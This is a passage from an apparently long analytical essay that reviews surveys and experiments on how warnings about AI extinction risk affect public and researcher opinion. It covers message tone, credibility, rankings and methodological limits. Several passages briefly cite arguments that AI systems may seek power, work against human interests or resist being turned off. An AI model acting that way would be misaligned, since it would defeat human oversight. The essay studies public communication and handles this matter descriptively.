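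Hou and colleagues asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, so the fall in agreement does not show that the texts backfired. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, for example that AI systems can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged starker ones, for example that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers. It fell about 0.2 points less for them than the average for people who read about language models, and almost 0.6 points less than for people who read about recommendation systems. These differences, which Hou and colleagues did not test, are only a hint that the packet raised concern.

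The wording of the safety-testing questions changed too, but the question about society stayed the same. The main worry with that question is a demand effect, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who rates AI's effect on society, reads eight pages of warnings and then answers the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher expects. The neutral groups went through the same routine without becoming gloomier, so repetition alone didn't cause the shift. But they had no such hint about the expected answer, so the comparison doesn't rule out a demand effect.

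### Concern about present harms

Many critics of AI doom complain that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. This complaint has little to do with style, but if it is right, people who work on those harms have good reason to resent those who give the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments around this "distraction hypothesis".

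In the first experiment, by contrast, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In the third experiment, the effect was 0.12 points and was not significant after correction.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just outside the conventional limit of 0.05. The third experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. The third experiment's figure should count for more because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, rather than one of each kind as in the second.

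The results for perceived likelihood were similar. Readers of the catastrophe headlines rated present harms 0.36 points more likely in the second experiment and 0.07 points more likely in the third, but neither difference was significant after correction.

In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the catastrophes literally, since human extinction is worse than a biased decision. Perhaps they gave lower impact ratings to events they didn't believe would happen. If so, headlines that make a catastrophe seem a little more possible still leave most readers far from thinking that preventing one should take priority.

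In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's statement about the research, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further and called the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones simply untrue. Its author also took offence at Hoes's use of "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, but argued that the phrase made the finding more credible because any bias she had ran against it. He or she accepted the result despite disliking the tone, which was easier because the result was welcome.

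The experiments measured individuals' opinions, but critics are often talking about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between the two kinds of harm, even though a reader can worry about both at once.

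### Regulation, a pause and further reading

A warning might frighten people without persuading them to support any action. Roniger asked her participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance.

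Roniger also asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, and the fear article won the most support for it. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support a pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to. This fits an objection raised in the effective altruists' debate about sounding weird, that people who accept a mild version of the problem will choose mild remedies. A communicator who wants a regulator could use any of Roniger's articles, but one who wants AI companies to stop would lose some support by sounding hopeful.

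A 2025 experiment in *Science Communication* tested a less apocalyptic text on more people. Hou and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect that warnings can shift opinion. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read one of similar length on its dangers, including surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. Respondents answered on scales from 1 to 7.

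| Outcome | Article on dangers | Article on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Support for developing AI further | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | No significant change |

The article on dangers moved opinion two or three times as far as the article on benefits. But support for regulation rose by much less than support for AI fell. Readers may have found it easier to turn against the technology than to want the government to regulate it, or many may have already supported regulation, so their support couldn't rise much.

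The length of the text may matter. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed people a single sentence with a picture. Support for AI was 58 per cent with no message and 55 per cent after a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", so the message did little to help or hurt the case for caution. Such a slogan is closer than a whole article to what most outsiders see of the AI risk debate.

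None of these findings shows that people acted on what they read. Roniger's participants said how likely they were to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months, and both the fear and the hope articles raised those intentions a little. Witte's model predicts that frightened people who see no remedy will avoid the subject, which would have lowered those intentions. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first experiment whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action, but their article concentrates on beliefs about AI's capability, likelihood and impact.

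### Fear against credibility

Roniger's readers found the fear article less credible than the hopeful one, as LessWrong's critics predict. Her experiment allows a rough check on whether this loss of credibility cancels the gain from fear.

She asked participants what emotions the article had aroused and how credible they found it. She then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each article's effect came through those emotions and credibility judgements. In an invented example, fear raises perceived risk by 0.8 points and lost credibility lowers it by 0.3. A researcher who looks only at the total sees a gain of 0.5 and misses the reduction from lost credibility.

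Her analysis suggested that the alarming article raised perceived risk mainly by arousing fear, and that its lower credibility limited the rise without reversing it. Fear also outweighed lower credibility in its effect on support for the pause. Fear increased support for regulation too, but the hopeful article made up for arousing less of it, because readers found it more credible and came away thinking that regulation would work. That agrees with the 2015 meta-analysis, in which frightening health messages were more effective when they offered assurance about the remedy.

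The estimates of these separate paths are much weaker evidence than the comparisons between articles, because Roniger assigned the articles at random but not the emotions. People already worried about AI probably felt more fear while reading and supported a pause more, so fear could look like the cause of support when their existing worry caused both. Credibility ratings have the same problem, because readers tend to find a text credible when they already agree with it.

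Another limit, raised by a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such dangers, is that each tone had only one article, so some other feature of the text might explain the results. The hopeful article also contained more information about solutions. Separating the effect of tone from that of content would require several fearful and several hopeful articles, all making the same claims. Roniger acknowledged that this was her first study of this kind, that she had one summer to write it, and that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Her findings are best treated as an early result that someone should repeat.

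A loss of credibility could also do more harm over time than a single survey shows. Someone who finds one alarming article slightly exaggerated may still end up more worried, but after a dozen such articles from the same author, they may stop opening them. None of these experiments followed readers for long enough to test this.

The *Science Communication* experiment found a different drawback. The article on dangers moved readers 0.22 points away from the view that science can overcome almost any problem and towards the view that it replaces old problems with new ones. Readers also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Campaigners for caution would welcome the second change, but the first could make their work harder, since many of the people who give these warnings are scientists and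 much of what they propose is more research.

### When readers also meet the other side

Most of these experiments gave readers a warning without a reply, whereas outsiders usually see the argument alongside objections. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes a looser test that included some objections. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote summaries of arguments for existential risk and showed them to members of the American public. Their work also appeared on LessWrong, so it is closer to the forum's reasoning than the other experiments here.

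However, the texts were not alarming. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument in short, dry steps. One argument begins with the premise that people will build systems that pursue goals on their own, and ends with AIs directing the future against human interests. A list of counterarguments follows.

People who also saw the counterarguments tended to lower their estimate of the risk. This is the clearest case in these studies of a text about AI risk leaving people less worried, and neither fear nor tone explains it. The comparison is between successive rounds of what Grace and Young called a "casual little survey", so it is weaker evidence than a random split within one survey. A reader of AI Impacts' post found it embarrassing for humanity that adding counterarguments "so dramatically reverses the sign", and suggested following each counterargument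 with a response.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised people's estimates most. Arguments about dangerous new agents, the kind of AI that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes, ranked lower, which is another awkward result for LessWrong. On average, participants did not find any argument very compelling.

### The same content in different words

LessWrong writers often describe AI systems as wanting, preferring or scheming. Critics say that such anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities and traits to machines, misleads the public. Hou and colleagues tested this by changing the wording of a text while keeping its content the same. Testing the complaint about LessWrong requires the same kind of comparison.

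In one experiment, 718 people received one of four neutral packets, which described either language models or recommendation systems in either human or mechanical terms. For example, one packet said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while its mechanical counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them". With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

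Hou and colleagues concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their data support that for anthropomorphic language read in a single sitting, but not for style in general, because the wording they varied was mild and the packets took no side on AI. A reader who does not notice the word "think" may still be put off by a writer who is scornful or claims to be certain. The Doomsday packet cannot show the effect of style either, because Hou and colleagues did not write a calmer version of it.

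### Changing the speaker

Very few researchers have tested whether the messenger matters by attributing the same warning about AI to different sources. Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) contains the answers of 635 Chinese adults from an April 2026 experiment that did this. The information about AI risk came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science personalities. The experiment also varied whether the risk was visible, making twelve groups of about 53 people. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. The dataset contains raw answers without an analysis, and none of the six sources resembles a campaigning group such as MIRI.

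Another online experiment, on AI's environmental impact, found that negative information raised support for regulation, but that it made very little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. Both are conventional sources, so comparing them is a weak test of whether a messenger's reputation matters. The commenter's brother associated LessWrong with a cult, which is a far worse reputation than either profession has.

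Naming an expert may also help less than communicators expect. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a national panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025 rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, largely because they believed AI science is causing unintended consequences. In Grace and Young's survey, the argument from expert opinion raised estimates of the risk less than any other argument, although campaigners use it constantly. But in two preregistered experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI that benefits society. People may find scientists more believable when they vouch for a benefit than when they warn about their own field, but nobody has compared the two directly.

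### Readers who had agreed to read

The people in these experiments had signed up for a survey, and several of the researchers removed those who were not attentive enough. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and dropped anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. They kept 97 per cent of the Doomsday readers, compared with about 90 per cent of those who read neutral packets. Frightening material may have held readers' attention better, but each packet had its own questions, and the Doomsday ones may have been easier.

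In the *Science Communication* experiment, the survey ended for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group, which had no article to read, finished with 1,330 people, compared with 877 in the group that read about dangers and 829 in the group that read about benefits. If the researchers aimed for equal groups, more than a third of the people who were shown an article are missing from the results, but they may have planned a larger control group.

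Excluding people who glance at a warning and leave could hide the harm that LessWrong's critics describe. But the cheerful article ended up with slightly fewer readers than the alarming one, which suggests that people dropped out more from haste or boredom than from disgust at the message.

### How close the texts come to LessWrong's

| Experiment | Alarming text | Main comparison | Did tone vary while the claim stayed the same? |
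|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five news headlines with opening lines | No headlines | No |
| Roniger | One article on the risks alone | No article, or a hopeful or mixed one | Partly; the articles also differed in content |
| *Science Communication* (2025) | A mock news article on everyday dangers | A definition of AI | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages from a report, a newspaper and an AI company | The same readers' earlier answers | No, for the Doomsday packet |

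Hoes and Gilardi removed differences in style by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. This suited their question, but it took out the style that LessWrong's critics object to. The Doomsday packet was more dramatic, with a passage on AI that "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". But it still used the word "may", called for precautions, and lacked the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

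Of the five parts of the rhetoric, these researchers tested the claim itself fairly often and emotional tone once, imperfectly. They did not vary stated certainty, private jargon or talk of force. No alarming text they tested reliably lowered concern about AI or support for regulating it. Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment came close to finding such a drop, but their third did not, and the drop in Grace and Young's survey followed counterarguments. The smaller experiments could still have missed a modest backfire among a minority.

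The finding also leaves room for a milder criticism, that extinction is a poor choice of subject even if it repels nobody, because another subject might persuade people more. Extinction was the weakest theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) came closest to studying people who encountered the rhetoric in person. Its participants attended a talk at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but they had chosen to come, and the study had no control group.

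## Message rankings and before-and-after surveys

A randomised experiment can show whether a warning changes people's views. Campaigners with room for only one warning have to choose between several, and some have asked the public to rank the options. Others have surveyed people before and after an article, a video or a talk. Both methods are cruder than a randomised experiment, but researchers have used before-and-after surveys to test Yudkowsky's and Soares's own words.

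### Six kinds of warning

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They asked which messages would make people most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

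They used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from small sets. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. One person saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

One simple score for a message is the percentage of showings in which people picked it as the most compelling minus the percentage in which they picked it as the least compelling. A message shown 3,500 times and picked as most compelling 700 times and least compelling 1,050 times would score 20 minus 30, or −10. A score of zero means that people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often. The advantage of MaxDiff is that people have to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks.

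Jobs scored highest and children also did very well, with little difference between the three messages about them. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme in all groups.

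With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can sharply lower the theme's average. This happened with the mental health theme, where one message described AI as a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero.

The messages also used different tactics, though the tactic made less difference than the subject. Among messages about jobs and children, those framed around the risk did better than vivid stories or appeals to consensus. This fits Soares's advice to name the danger plainly, though his advice was about other subjects.

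### Finishing last without repelling anyone

A message can rank last without backfiring. In a made-up example, a message about extinction raises support for regulation by 5 points compared with no message, and every rival message raises it by 8. Respondents who judge the messages accurately will pick the extinction message as the least compelling whenever they see it. It will finish last, even though a campaign that used only that message would still raise support by 5 points.

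Now suppose the extinction message lowers support by 5 points and every rival lowers it by 2. The ranking would be the same, because MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and some will be negative even if every message is persuasive. A control group that read no message would distinguish the two cases. Hoes and Gilardi included such a group and found that catastrophe headlines raised concern, which makes the first case more likely.

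Respondents also judged what would move them to act, but nobody checked what they did afterwards. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that ranked first as a call to action may not lead to much action.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and Trippenbach and colleagues wrote the paper with partners at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations to help campaigners mobilise the public. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious hostility to that theme. But they wanted to show that their own strategy, appealing to everyday concerns, would mobilise more people, and they chose the sentences that represented each side.

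Their plan is for public anger about everyday harms to lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit that it could stall at small measures such as age limits for chatbots. A message about jobs may win more signatures than one about extinction, but few of those signers will be seeking a treaty on superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a popular movement specifically about catastrophic risk would be difficult to build "or even counterproductive". The ranking gives some support to the claim that it would be difficult, but none to the claim that it could be counterproductive. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management theory applies to AI.

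### Soares before an audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions after that. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

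The researchers asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, and the researchers used the midpoints to calculate averages. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one.

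| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

The 15 people who knew little about the subject most resemble the outsiders LessWrong's critics worry about, and none of them lowered their estimate. But the group is very small. Even if 18 per cent of such newcomers would lower their estimate, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

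The drop among the self-described experts came from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to engage with Kestin's counterarguments, such as the argument that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would because they learn from human data. That is possible, but two people are too few to establish a trend or explain it. The researchers also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when someone who had just heard many new arguments might rate their earlier knowledge lower than they would have an hour before. This could account for part of the pattern in the table.

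Self-selection is a bigger problem. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and people who found the title ridiculous had little reason to come. The audience's average estimate was already about 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the Harvard group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

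A demand effect is also possible, although anonymous answers make it less likely. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in finding a rise. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these weaknesses, but a replication by researchers with no connection to MIRI would be more convincing.

About 180 people attended. The first survey was answered by 129 of them and the second by 113, with 40 answering only the first and 24 only the second. The averages leave out the reactions of those 40, who could include people who disliked Soares so much that they left early or refused to answer again.

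Those 40 people would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the gain among the 89. A fall that large is unlikely, and many of them probably left for unrelated reasons or didn't bother to scan the code again. But the complaint about LessWrong could be right even if the average didn't fall. If eight of the 40 had left because the talk put them off, the published results would be the same as if they had left for other reasons. Kestin and Soares also did not ask whether people trusted the speaker or would listen to him again, so even someone who completed both surveys could have been persuaded by the argument but put off by the speaker, and the data wouldn't show it.

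### Articles and videos, including Yudkowsky's

The Existential Risk Observatory ran similar tests in the months around the release of ChatGPT. These tests are now mainly of historical interest because most people knew far less about AI then. Its *Paper Summary*, published in March 2023, describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions, read or watched a media item, and answered again.

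The items included videos featuring Elon Musk and the YouTuber PewDiePie, CNN and CNBC pieces on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Salon, Vox, the *Washington Post* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The published lists include nothing by Yudkowsky or Soares. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

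The Existential Risk Observatory also counted how many people each item had made more aware of the risk. It grouped people whose estimate fell with people whose estimate stayed the same, and classed both as showing no effect. The average includes the falls, so the rises must have outweighed them, but the counts don't show how many people became less worried, which is a serious flaw for anyone looking for a backfire.

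Readers disagreed about whether the speaker mattered. One, commenting on the summary by Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, thought the CNN clip had worked especially well because Hawking had a reputation as a genius and was less divisive than Musk or PewDiePie. Another objected that reputation could not explain it, because the CNBC piece had produced unremarkable results. That piece was also about Hawking, so his name alone was evidently not enough.

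In April 2023, the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people for each, and reported the results on the EA Forum. One was Yudkowsky's article for *TIME*, "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down", probably his most notorious text, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

| Item | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk, in points | Rise in concern on a scale from 0 to 10 |
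|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in *TIME* | 11 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher Stuart Russell on CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| Psychologist Gary Marcus on CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* on how to stop AI going rogue | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response to AI | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Barten and Roman Yampolskiy in *TIME* | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on an AI "godfather" | About 4 | 0.9 |

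Yudkowsky's article produced the largest rise in the estimate and a middling rise in concern. After reading it, 48 per cent of participants gave AI a more prominent place among the possible causes of extinction. The figure was also 48 per cent for the CNN and CNBC items, and 52 per cent for *The Economist*.

The most useful comparison is between the two *TIME* articles, because the magazine's reputation was the same for both. Yudkowsky's article raised the mean estimate by about 7 points more than Barten and Yampolskiy's. Barten's organisation ran the test, so any bias in favour of its own director's article would have worked against this result. But if individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 50 would be about 8 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. The articles differed in argument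 and length as well as tone.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, the average share who said AI companies should pause for at least six months the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 rose from 24 to 39 per cent. Support ended highest, at 54 per cent, among people who had seen the CNN or CNBC item. Readers of Yudkowsky's article rated their likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause 1.5 points higher than before, on a scale from 0 to 10. The rise was the same for the CNN item and smaller for the others. But the question did not ask which way they would vote, so angry opponents of a pause could also have become more likely to vote.

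In one exception, the share of people who firmly supported a pause fell among those who saw a Fox News item. Only 55 to 62 per cent of the Fox News groups expressed some trust in the channel, compared with more than 80 per cent for the other outlets. The Observatory concluded that warnings work better when they come from trusted sources. Credibility theory predicts the same, but the Fox News items also differed in content, and a group of 50 people is too small to provide strong evidence.

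None of these surveys had a control group, so some of the rise may come from demand effects, where respondents give the answers they think the researchers want. This is less of a problem for comparisons between items, since all the groups had a similar hint about what those answers were. The Existential Risk Observatory recruited through Prolific, an online platform, and a commenter on its first summary warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74 per cent having preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. If conservatives react worse to talk of shutting down an industry, these surveys would understate how much such talk puts people off.

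A later pilot by Wilson, who argues for more public campaigning, used a gentler text, a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. After reading it, 52 per cent of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson asked them how much their concern had changed, which makes the expected answer even easier to guess than asking the same question before and after reading.

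Still, these tests don't support the idea that Yudkowsky's manner makes most readers dismiss him. People who read his most provocative article, published in a respected magazine, became more worried about AI, by about as much as people who heard a professor on television. However, the readers were paid to read the article, and nobody asked them what they thought of its author.

### Public awareness since 2022

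The Observatory has also tracked whether Americans think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. It asks them to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts them as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers.

| Survey | Share who mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
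| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The latest figure comes from a post by the Existential Risk Observatory after the summer of 2026. With about 300 people in a survey, the margin of error is around 5 points either way, so the rise from 12 to 15 per cent could be chance, but the rise from 24 to 34 per cent probably is not. Barten calls the method rough. Some respondents don't take the questions seriously, and he does not think the 34 per cent means much by itself.

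Wording also strongly affects such figures. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) contrasts the Observatory's open question with polls by the company YouGov that let people pick up to three threats from a list. About 17 per cent picked AI in 2023, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 38 per cent for climate change. An open question is harder because people have to think of AI themselves, so its results are comparable only with earlier answers to the same question.

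Awareness therefore grew almost fivefold in the period when Yudkowsky published his *TIME* article and his book with Soares. Their rhetoric did not stop the idea from spreading, but we cannot tell from a single trend whether it sped up the spread, slowed it or had no effect. Barten suspects that the latest jump came from faster progress in AI and from a "rogue AI summer" that received much media attention.

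Trippenbach and colleagues found less encouraging evidence in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, with a small peak when hundreds of AI figures signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. But the data end in September 2025, before the two highest awareness figures were recorded, and people may know about a danger without searching for it.

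Awareness of the risk also doesn't amount to support for what LessWrong's writers want. In his post on the December 2025 survey, Otto Barten thought it was still unlikely that most people would support regulation aimed specifically at extinction. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* replied that if a quarter of the public named AI among its top three threats, raising awareness was nearly done. If the commenter is right, the style of a warning now matters less for making people aware of the risk than for what they are willing to do about it.

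### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

The simplest way to find out whether people dislike the messenger is to ask those who rejected the message. Moss and Sleegers (2023) did something close to this for Rethink Priorities in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in May 2023, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the paper, an earlier survey found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

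The researchers asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. Of these, 342 disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. One comment could fall under several themes.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
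| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

All of these reasons concern the substance of the argument, not the messenger or the tone. The closest to an objection about tone is the complaint about science fiction, which about ten people made, but they mostly meant that the danger is unreal. One respondent objected to the "fearful/pessimistic approach" and wanted people to embrace AI, but the researchers discussed this comment under the benefits of the technology. The other categories may include a few similar remarks, but dislike of the tone was clearly not a common explanation.

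This counts against the idea that outsiders reject warnings of extinction mainly because of how people express them. It is much weaker evidence about LessWrong, because the statement contained almost nothing that critics of the forum dislike. It was one calm sentence of 22 words, with no jargon, no probability and no call for force, and AI researchers and company heads had signed it. People might answer the same question very differently after reading a chapter by Yudkowsky.

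The wording did have some effect, however. Many people who thought other problems mattered more objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and Moss and Sleegers point out that some of them might still support action against the risk. Others named climate change, which the statement left out. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43 per cent against 28 per cent). A statement that made the same claim about extinction and called for action on AI, but didn't rank it beside other dangers, might have put off fewer of them.

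People's own explanations are also imperfect evidence. Someone who distrusts technology executives, or finds the subject embarrassing, may instead write that climate change is more urgent, because that sounds like a better reason. One reader of the study suspected that most people ask whether people like themselves are worried, and that "nerdy white men" were the wrong group to deliver the warning. Rethink Priorities replied that its surveys had found women more supportive than men of both a pause and regulation, which does not fit that theory well. It added that an experiment with different messengers would be fairly easy to run.

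## How AI researchers respond to the arguments and to their style

The public can support limits on AI, but AI researchers would have to build it differently. They can also check the technical steps of an argument, so a text that worries a general reader may irritate them. People in AI safety have surveyed and interviewed AI researchers several times, and much of that work dates from 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

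### Eight introductions to AI safety

In December 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns published the study closest to this question. They picked authors at random from the 2021 programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 took part. Each participant went through eight introductions to AI safety in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. Gates and Burns then roughly ranked the introductions on each of these three measures.

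| Reading or talk | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, blog posts titled "More Is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what researchers think about AI | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3= | 2= | 4= |
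| Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 6= | Not listed | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Effective altruists think highly of Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, the three whom the researchers liked least. Gates and Burns concluded that material the community likes may not work on machine-learning researchers, who preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. In written comments, participants said they wanted empirical evidence and repeatedly objected to philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or on fears.

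LessWrong's critics make much the same complaints. But the reading list included nothing by Yudkowsky or Soares, and Cotra and Carlsmith write patiently and hedge their claims. A researcher who finds Carlsmith too speculative would probably dislike a book that predicts everyone's death, but this is a guess, since the participants never saw that book.

The sample was also very small. If the gap between a person's scores for two readings had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is another guess, the margin of error for the average gap would be about three quarters of a point, so only the larger differences in the ranking deserve much trust.

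### Did they dislike the presentation or the claim?

Readers of the study disagreed about what it had found. One commenter thought the researchers liked arguments for AI safety only when they left out the danger. If so, the researchers objected to the claim of danger itself, and rewriting the arguments would help only by removing that claim. Another commenter noted that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk in the winning posts and hardly mentions alignment. A third observed that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won.

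If the first of these readings is right, Steinhardt's victory would mean little. One commenter expected that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but would at least learn from Gates's talk that alignment is a field of research and why some people in it fear a catastrophe. Others defended a gentle start, because a text that fits what researchers already believe may set them thinking and make them more receptive a year later. This made one commenter fear that the community was choosing its arguments for their persuasiveness rather than their truth. Someone replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue.

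The ratings can't settle the dispute because the readings differ in too many ways. Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher who wrote short posts with technical examples and a modest conclusion. Carlsmith is a philosopher, and participants watched or read 37 minutes of his case that AI systems may seek power over humanity. Someone who preferred Steinhardt could have been responding to his profession, his brevity, his examples or the mildness of his claim, and the scores don't show which. The order of the readings was also fixed, so an early one may have affected how people judged the later ones.

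Gates's talk counts against the simplest version of the objection to content, that the subject alone put participants off. Gates discussed alignment and existential risk for most of the 48 minutes, and the talk still came second. However, it was about interviews with researchers much like the participants, and it included those researchers' counterarguments. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, though Gates doubted that this had helped the talk, because they criticised the readings freely.

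One commenter suspected that the complaints were really about status, and that people call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect but speculative or philosophical when it comes from a nobody. They suggested testing this by giving researchers the same articles with the authors' names swapped. Gates and Burns thought status probably mattered but lacked the money, time and access to researchers to run the test.

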